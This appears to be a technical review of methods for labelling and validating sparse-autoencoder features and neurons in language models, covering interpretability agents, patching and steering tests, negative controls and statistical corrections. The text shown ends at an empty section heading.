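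Some published counterexamples are also debatable. One supposed false positive describes someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which many people would call reasoning. The feature may detect first-person planning, which is narrower than reasoning but more than a particular wording.

Some paraphrases had the opposite problem and lost the reasoning. In one original passage, the writer considers how to answer a question about progress in AI. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly and that recent models produce high-quality images and text. A real reasoning feature shouldn't activate on that paraphrase. The paraphrased arithmetic problems are better evidence because they still include the worked calculation. To settle such cases, people who haven't seen the activations could judge whether each text contains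 reasoning.

Ma and colleagues' selection method may also have favoured features that detect cues. They picked the features that best separated reasoning from web text, and a feature for reasoning itself could rank below the top 100 if cue detectors separate the two more cleanly. Two other ranking methods gave mostly the same features, so they don't rule out this bias. A better comparison would use ordinary text in the same style as the reasoning, so that style alone could not put a feature on the list.

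The small overlap between candidate lists also supports Ma and colleagues' view. For the same model and layer, the lists of 100 candidates from the two sets of reasoning texts shared only 11 to 32 features, whereas a general reasoning feature should stand out whichever texts the researchers use.

Even if every candidate is a cue detector, the model may represent reasoning across many features. Absorption could cause this if separate features for algebra, planning and legal argument left no single feature that fires on all three. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A researcher could test it by training a linear classifier on the whole layer and running it on the same counterexamples. If the classifier identified reasoning where each individual feature failed, the information would be in the layer but not in any one feature.

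The study gives strong evidence that contrasting reasoning with web text is a poor way to find reasoning features, but it doesn't establish that models have no such features.

### Agents that design their own tests

In Ma and colleagues' study, people designed the search and a language model filled in the details. Other systems let a language model plan the experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced an early one, MAIA, for image networks. MAIA writes short programs that generate or edit pictures and measure a neuron's response, then uses the result to plan the next test. If a neuron seemed to detect tennis balls, for example, MAIA could generate a tennis court without a ball and check whether the neuron still responded.

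MAIA's developers tested it partly on artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew, and its descriptions were comparable to human experts'. It was less dependable in later use. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA produced no description on the first run for about 10 neurons from one network and 20 from another, even with a newer language model. Researchers still use the approach. For example, the agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts in much the same way, with a limit of 25 rounds.

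*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent for language models. The agent starts with four possible explanations of a feature, writes text to test each, and accepts, rejects or revises them according to the activations. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither made the feature fire, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature fired on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, but not on a sentence about a door lock.

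Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. On average, 59% of the texts written from the agent's labels made the feature fire, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The agent's labels were only slightly more accurate at predicting activations on other text, scoring 0.71 against 0.64. This smaller gain would be expected if some of the agent's labels were too narrow, because texts written from a narrow label can all make the feature fire even when the label misses much of what the feature does.

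Another agent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), makes its near-misses more systematically. For every proposed label, it writes 12 texts that should make the feature fire and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. It then scores the label on seven measures and revises it. For one feature, the first label was about expressions of knowledge in discussions of technology. The revised labels correctly described the text as informal French.

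A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. High percentages are to be expected because the original label competed against as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Comparing the original and final labels directly, on texts written for neither, would be more informative.

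In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the task. They gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and asked each to find the best match among 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. Across 20 concepts, the best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 at separating texts with the concept from other texts, including near-misses such as English sentences about Portuguese. Features chosen by experts scored 99. On steering, the highest score for any agent was 31, compared with 58 for the experts' features.

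But the experts' choices are an imperfect standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn that expert explanations can be incomplete and that an agent may reproduce published findings from memory. In Tan and colleagues' test, one agent found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature. The agent's feature still scored only 64 overall, against 95 for the experts' feature, because other features fired more strongly on the same text.

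The agents were often better at designing near-misses than at interpreting the results. When looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated at 33 on a sentence about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave 44 and 25. It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model chose one that fired more strongly on an English translation (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8).

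Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature that detects clinical symptoms. The feature it chose had an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this activation as negligible. Fixed thresholds like those in Ma and colleagues' study would help prevent this kind of mistake, because the agent couldn't decide after seeing the result that a strong false alarm didn't matter.

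## What do ablation, patching and steering add?

Even well-chosen test inputs show only what makes a unit fire, not how its firing affects the model. A label can be right about one and wrong about the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Neither "business competition" nor "war" alone describes both its inputs and its effect.

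Researchers have to change a unit's activation to learn how it affects the model. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average, which shows how the model behaves without it. Patching replaces the activation with its value on another input, which tests whether it carries a particular piece of information. Steering adds to the activation while the model generates text. This shows what the unit can make the model do, but the activation is sometimes stronger than it ever is on ordinary text.

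### Patching a year

Huang and colleagues used patching to test whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons in the way that GPT-4's labels suggest. Suppose a neuron's label is "years", and the model reliably completes "The year after Y is" with the correct year. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
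3. Read the model's answer.

If the neuron carries the year, the answer should be 2001. If the model still answers 2024, it doesn't depend on the neuron for the year in this task, even if the neuron fires on every year in the dataset.

The model might still use the neuron in some other task, so one failed task is weak evidence against a label. Huang and colleagues treat one successful task as strong support for a label, and each failed task as a reason for less confidence. They wrote two tasks for each concept. For the concept of numbers, for example, the tasks were converting miles to kilometres and comparing two dates. Their concepts covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, or 27% of the total.

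The researchers patched between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer and measured how often the model gave the expected answer. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by correlation, which means picking neurons that fired on the target words in the test texts and not on other words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than those chosen by correlation. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

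The success of correlation shows that influential neurons existed but the labels did not identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The comparison favours correlation, which used the words in the test itself, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from general text. The results are also from 2023 and concern neurons in a 2019 model, so they are weak evidence about sparse autoencoder features.

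### Writing labels from effects

A label written from a feature's inputs may not predict its effects well. Paulo and colleagues therefore wrote separate labels based on the effects of increasing a feature's activation. They steered each feature on ten short prompts, listed the next tokens whose probability increased most, and had Llama 3.1 8B summarise what those tokens had in common.

Their *intervention score* measures how well such a label describes text that the model writes under steering:

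*S* = average of [log *p*(*z* | *i*) − log *p*(*z* | *g*)]

Here *z* is the label, *i* is a text the model wrote while the researchers steered the feature, and *g* is a text it wrote from the same prompt without steering. A scoring model reads each text followed by an unfinished statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and *p* is the probability it gives to the label as the completion. If it gives "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the unsteered text and 0.01 after the steered text, that pair contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. If the label is equally probable after both texts, the pair contributes zero.

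Without a limit on strength, a researcher could get a high score from almost any feature. Enough steering can make a model repeat one word whatever the prompt, and that word would then be an excellent label. Adding the same amount to every feature's activation wouldn't solve this, because some features affect the output far more than others. Paulo and colleagues instead match the size of the effect, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

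KL = sum over tokens of *p*(token) × log [*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

Here, *p* is the model's usual probabilities for the next token, and *q* is its probabilities under steering. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If two tokens were equally likely and steering makes one of them 90% likely, the divergence is about 0.51. The researchers adjusted each feature's steering until the average divergence was within 10% of a chosen value.

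At matched strength, labels for trained features scored higher than labels for features of a random autoencoder, and higher than the same labels shuffled among the features. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features whose input labels did badly on fuzzing tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The "reputation" feature mentioned earlier is in this layer, and its input label had a detection score of only 0.6. It fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Many different passages can lead up to such a word, so the feature's effect is much easier to describe than its inputs. A low detection score can therefore mean that the researcher should have described the feature's effect instead of its inputs.

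Gur-Arieh and colleagues used both kinds of test to compare labels based on a feature's inputs with labels based on its outputs. The input-based labels came from top-activating examples. One set of output-based labels came from *vocabulary projection*, which multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens the feature promotes directly. Another came from *token change*, which amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose scores change most.

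The output test used text generated by separately steering the labelled feature and two random features, each at matched KL divergence. GPT-4o mini read the label and the three sets of text, then chose which set matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Features | Top examples | Vocabulary projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
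| Llama 3.1 8B, neuron layers | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2, neuron layers | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

(The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.) Labels from outputs were clearly better for the Gemma features, but the margins of error overlap in the other rows. Many labels of every kind also failed. On GPT-2's neuron layers, labels from top examples were hardly better than guesses.

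The input test checked whether sentences written to fit the label activated the feature more, on average, than unrelated sentences did. For the Llama features in the table, 56% of labels from top examples passed, compared with 20% from vocabulary projection and 25% from token change. The test is easy because the unrelated sentences are not near-misses, so even a label that is much too broad could pass. The labels that failed were therefore probably far from the feature's usual inputs.

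Labels that used all three sources generally did better than labels from any one of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, an input label from top examples and an output label from vocabulary projection. They chose features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different but compatible aspects, such as business and war. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and the remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

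Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's dataset and built prompts from the tokens and labels that the output methods produced. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the neuron layers. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker and one token were enough.

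### Do discovery scores predict effects?

Intervening on every feature takes a lot of compute, so researchers often choose features by how closely their activations follow the behaviour of interest. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this can fail. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output. A graph of the output against the first feature's activation would be a straight line, yet steering the first feature would do nothing. Ordinary text can't reveal the difference if it never activates one feature without the other. An input that gives them different activations would help, but if none exists, the researcher has to intervene or look inside the model.

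Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the model's activations in a direction in which they don't vary across the observed inputs, no score based only on the activations and outputs for those inputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect. This holds when nothing further is known about how the model turns activations into outputs.

A researcher with access to the weights does have that knowledge. One backward pass per prompt computes the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying this sensitivity by the planned change predicts the effect.

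Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with a linear regression of the output on each feature's activation. They used four models and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. For features that a statistical discovery method had selected, the gradient prediction was typically 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the regression slope, depending on the model. Small steering experiments agreed closely with the gradient.

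A second test removed one feature at a time. When a removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression could score below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their regression used only the activation at the last token, so it predicted zero for any feature that had fired only on earlier tokens.

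In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the discovery method had ranked first barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although removing it changed the layer's activations only a quarter as much as removing the first. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

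The gradient's predictions usually had the right sign when the researchers steered a feature by its highest observed activation, but at five times that strength they were off by more than half for most features. Templeton and colleagues steered at −5 times the maximum to make Claude correct faulty code, so small interventions might not have predicted that result. The gradient predicts how much a chosen output will change, but that doesn't establish that a label explains the change.

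### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the weights and use interventions to check what they find. Without using any text, they compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's representations of input tokens to see which tokens should activate the feature, and its decoder direction with the output weights to see which next tokens it should promote.

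Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and its effect concentrates on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met these conditions. The share depends on the researchers' thresholds, but the pattern across layers was fairly stable when the thresholds changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, early-layer features mostly matched particular input tokens, while late-layer features mostly promoted particular output tokens. A label written only from outputs would miss most of what the early-layer features do.

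To test the predictions, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text where it fired most strongly. For comparison, they also removed a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. They measured how much each removal changed the score of the token that the semantic feature should promote most. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

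This wide gap is less surprising than it looks, because Liu and Deng chose the token that the semantic feature's own weights point towards and had no reason to expect the other feature to affect it. The result does show that later layers don't cancel the semantic feature's effect on the token, at least where the feature fires strongly, but not how the two features compare on the rest of the output.

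Some features did not promote any obvious word but affected attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to identify features that should change which tokens a given token attends to, and others that should make a token attract attention. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the predicted attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature. For the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. Such a feature may have a clear function that no list of typical inputs or promoted words would reveal.

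### Misleading effects

If ablating a unit has no effect, the model may not use it, or another unit may have compensated for its loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that some components are normally inactive and start working only when another is removed. The label could then still be right about what the unit does in an intact model. Two units may also always carry the same information. Ablating both together can reveal either kind of duplication.

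If removing a feature makes a model worse at arithmetic, the feature may represent arithmetic, or removing it may have caused general damage to the model. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to measure the effect on tasks unrelated to the feature's label.

Steering a feature that responds to a cue instead of the concept can change a model's style without changing how it reasons, as in the earlier example of the word "wait". Researchers should therefore measure an outcome that depends on the concept itself, such as whether the answer is correct.

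An average steering effect can hide opposite effects on individual texts. Suppose steering raises a score by 2 on 70 texts and lowers it by 2 on the other 30. The average rise of 0.8 seems to support the label, but the label predicts the wrong direction for those 30 texts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, reports a real case in which a model was steered towards support for gun rights. The average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the examples.

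In the note's other case, the model reads a text such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the bag to" and should answer "Mary". One feature seemed important across the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it took part only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary". The note recommends reporting the variation along with the average, and checking whether a suspected property of the texts explains it. If researchers test many such properties until one fits, some will fit by chance.

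### A patch through a dormant pathway

A patch can mislead even when it produces exactly the predicted answer. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and outputs 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which equals *x*. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. The value *h*₁ also changes with the input, but its weight is 0, so it can't affect the output. The value *h*₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

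Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Replacing *h*₃ makes the output 5, as it should. But a researcher who didn't know how the network worked might instead patch the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Patching along a direction changes only the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

patched state = *h* + [(*h*′ − *h*) · *v*] *v*

With *h* = (1, 0, 1) and *h*′ = (5, 0, 5), the difference *h*′ − *h* is (4, 0, 4), and its component along *v* is 4/√2. Multiplying this by *v* gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to *h*.

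| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along *v* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give 5, but the patch along *v* doesn't change *h*₃. It uses the difference in *h*₁ to activate *h*₂, which is 0 on every real input. Ablation would mislead in the same way, because setting the component along *v* to zero is equivalent to patching from an input of 0 and makes the output 0.

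Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and used optimisation to find the direction with the strongest effect. They searched in a layer of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and separately in the residual stream. For each patch, they measured the percentage of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names that it removed. A figure above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name, and a negative figure means that the patch widened the gap in favour of the right one.

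| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in a neuron layer had a far larger effect than patching the entire layer. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed a part of the direction that has no effect on its own. A similar change to a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They conclude that the model does use the residual-stream direction, but that the neuron-layer direction works through a pathway that is normally dormant.

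Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard the dormant pathway as a fact about how the network represents information, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the copying network, they remove the part of the *h*₃ direction that can't affect the output and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output is then only 1.8 instead of 5, so *h*₃ itself would count as an illusion under this test.

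This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. But rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction *v*, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network either way. This is because the network has a single output, and every direction that can affect it leaves the same remainder. GPT-2's neuron layer writes to 768 dimensions, so the GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in their example are partly artificial, because rotating the hidden values would swap them.

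Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They think a patch that changes 4.2% of answers, on a task the model gets right about 92% of the time, has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so one that consistently removes half of the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. This argument is reasonable for a single component, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer removes none of the gap.

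How much this dispute matters depends on what the label is for. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can still be used to control the model, but it plays no part in how the model normally chooses a name, so it is a poor basis for monitoring the model or explaining that choice.

### What a convincing effect looks like

Causal support for a label is strongest when an intervention changes the labelled behaviour but not similar behaviours, and the same intervention on neighbouring units doesn't have that effect. For example, a hypothetical test of a "years" feature could patch in activations from sentences about the year 2000 and use the model's behaviour on page numbers as the similar behaviour.

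| | "The year after 2023 is" | "The page after page 2023 is" |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2024 | 2024 |
| "Years" feature patched | 2001 | 2024 |
| Neighbouring feature patched | 2024 | 2024 |

If the page number also changed to 2001, "numbers" would be a better label. If both answers became nonsense, the patch would have done general damage. If the neighbouring feature also produced 2001, the year might be spread over several features, or almost any change to that part of the layer might have the same result. The researcher should look at each pair of sentences as well as the average. They should also match interventions by the size of their effect on the output, since a neighbour that barely changes anything is a weak comparison.

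When Templeton and colleagues forced on their "addition" feature, the model treated a function that multiplies as one that adds. A fuller test would also check whether the model still handled subtraction and string operations correctly, and whether forcing on a nearby feature for arithmetic or function calls had the same effect.

A direction that works through a dormant pathway could still produce the whole pattern, because its effect can be just as specific. To rule this out, the researcher can patch the entire component, or remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, and check whether the effect remains.

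## What makes a negative control adequate?

A negative control is a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent if the label is right. Patching a neighbouring feature is one example. A good control removes the concept named in the label but keeps everything else that could explain the effect, such as a correlated cue. Random negatives usually fail the second requirement because they lack the cue as well as the concept.

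Any test of a label involves inputs, the label, a unit, a model and a judge (the person or language model that applies the label). Replacing one of these while keeping the rest the same guards against one kind of mistake.

| Replace | Example | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A near-miss in place of a positive | The unit responds to the concept, when it responds to a cue or something broader |
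| Label | A shuffled label, or a neighbouring feature's label | The label earned its score, when another label would have scored as well |
| Unit | A random direction, or a feature that fires about as often | This unit is special, when many others would do |
| Model | Random weights, or a randomised dictionary | Training produced the feature, when it comes from the text or the method |
| Judge | A scorer that never sees the label | The label predicted the firing, when the test gave away the answer |

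Passing one control doesn't guarantee passing another. In Chen's work on GPT-2, the labels passed a shuffled-label control, but Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests failed the judge control.

### Replacing the label or the unit

Label controls have a precedent in work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. A flexible probe can do well just by memorising which words are nouns. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the same probe to predict it. A probe can solve that task only by memorising the categories. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore good evidence that the activations encode the property only if it is well above its accuracy on the control task.

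Shuffled labels and random directions control for different explanations of an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behaviour, uses both. Shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect by itself. Using a random direction, drawn to match the usual spread of the layer's activations, tests whether any typical direction would produce it.

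Random directions may still be too weak a control. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines autoencoders for two small Pythia models. It labels each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature fired. The labelling test rejected all 16 artificial units, which included random directions and scrambled features. The researchers then removed real features that had passed the test and checked whether this harmed predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions.

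The controls for each feature were other features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Removal supported the label for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The effect was therefore specific to the labelled features, but more than half of the labels got no support from removal, even though the labelling test had rejected every artificial unit.

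Those failures are weak evidence against the labels unless the removal test can detect a real effect. The researchers checked this with positive controls, which were directions built to influence the relevant token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the features, so an insensitive test probably doesn't explain most of the failures. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is weak evidence against its label. A different intervention, switching features on where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of features.

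### Autoencoders on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found that parts of its brain predicted social emotions. They got this result because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper gives a similar example with a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

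In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered versions of those models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and then did the fuzzing test. The table shows the pattern for the largest model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model.

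| Version of the model | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Similar to trained |
| Random weights and embeddings | Similar to trained |
| Weights from before training | Similar to trained |
| Trained weights, new random embedding at every occurrence of a token | Near chance |

In the last row, tokens had no consistent embedding, and the scores collapsed even though the rest of the network was fully trained. This helps explain the other rows. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives the same embedding whenever the same token appears, and it passes much of that information on. An autoencoder can then find features that fire on "trainers", "papers" or "small", and a language model can easily predict when such features fire.

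Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in randomised models features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Some features of trained models fired on varied tokens and still had accurate labels. The average fuzzing score does not reflect this difference between trained and randomised models.

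In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion on LessWrong, several commenters thought the result reflected the scoring more than the autoencoders. One argued that single-token features are the easiest to label, which would explain the similar averages. Another expected features from random networks to look much worse on careful inspection. The discussion also quotes a 2023 check by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features but couldn't make sense of most of the others.

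This is compatible with the claims of Heap and colleagues, who don't deny that autoencoders capture something learned from trained models. In their smallest models, the randomised versions did score lower. The two sides disagree mostly about how surprising the result is, and neither treats a high average score as proof that a feature reflects learned computation.

A label can be correct even if its score matches one from a random network. "The word 'small'" may be an excellent label for a feature of a random network. The control matters when a label describes more than particular tokens, as "deception" or "errors in code" does, because a feature that has little to do with the concept could score well through token identity alone.

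### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues found that a fully random autoencoder usually does much worse than a trained one. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar result for medical text. One language model named features of Llama 3.1 8B, and a second had to pick out the activating passages from the name alone. Of 11,082 names, 1,772 (16%) passed, and the pass rate roughly halved when neurons or a random dictionary replaced the trained dictionary.

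Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested stricter controls that randomise only part of the autoencoder. The first fixes each decoder direction at a random value. The second lets each direction change during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder weights at random values, so training can change only the threshold at which a feature fires and the direction it adds.

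They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In their summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Interpretability is the accuracy of a detection test. Probing measures how well a single feature separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

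The summary figures come from different baselines, and no baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. These are the results for one common design of autoencoder:

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

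*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeatedly scored one autoencoder from the same layer of the same model. It estimates that a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least 0.016 on interpretability or 0.035 on probing. By that standard, the interpretability gap is probably real, but the best baseline's probing gap is too small to interpret. The baselines did less well in layer 19, where the trained autoencoders led the best baseline on probing by 0.05 and 0.08, depending on the design.

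Both decoder baselines keep the fully trained encoder, which determines when a feature fires. A label about when a feature fires can therefore be accurate even if the feature's decoder direction is random. This is a more basic reason not to conclude from these results that labels for trained features are no better than labels for random ones. The random encoder is the more relevant control for labels about when a feature fires, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

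Training can also change the decoder that stays near its random start more than it might seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)) in a direction learned during training. That is large compared with the cosine similarity between two random directions in a layer of 2,304 neurons, which typically has a magnitude of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a feature could almost never line up closely with a particular true direction, but it can still carry a good deal of information about one.

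Their conclusion about evaluation is well supported, though. The interpretability test used only random negatives, so it may have been too easy a test to distinguish the trained features from the others. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions that appeared with realistic, uneven frequencies. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

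### Choosing the best of thousands

Even a well-designed control can mislead if a researcher picks the feature after seeing the scores. Suppose a researcher tests a dictionary of 16,384 features on five positives and five near-misses, and each feature fires at random on half of all inputs. The chance that a given feature fires on all the positives and none of the near-misses is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features will get a perfect score by chance. With ten inputs of each kind, the expected number falls to 0.016.

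Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose every feature's true difference between two sets of texts is zero and the estimates have normally distributed errors. The largest of about 16,000 estimates will typically be four standard errors above zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence if that feature were the only one tested.

When a study selects the feature with the largest difference between two groups of inputs, an adequate control compares that difference with the largest ones the same search finds after the group labels are shuffled. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for features that activate more on one group of inputs than on another, and the largest difference was 31.55. The study shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference among all the features each time. These maximums averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55.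 Comparing the selected feature only with its own shuffled scores would not have corrected for the search across many features.

A researcher who wants a list of features instead of a single winner can use knockoffs, as Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did for features related to sentiment in film reviews. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features, but that the researcher generates without using the sentiment labels. A classifier then receives all the features and all the knockoffs, and each feature gets a score:

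*W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing about sentiment beyond what the others provide, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. To keep false discoveries to a share *q* of the list on average, the method picks the smallest threshold *t* for which

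(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

With *q* at 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve approximation, although the features' activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. A feature can also go unselected because the test was too weak or because a similar feature carries the same information, so his conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious doesn't follow.

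Corrections like these guard against chance associations, but not against mistaking a feature that detects a correlated cue for one that detects the concept itself. A feature that detects the word "wonderful" really is associated with positive reviews and should pass any such test, but labeling it "positive sentiment" would still be wrong. A researcher therefore needs near-misses as well, and should choose the feature on one set of data and test it on another.

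### How much a clean pass proves

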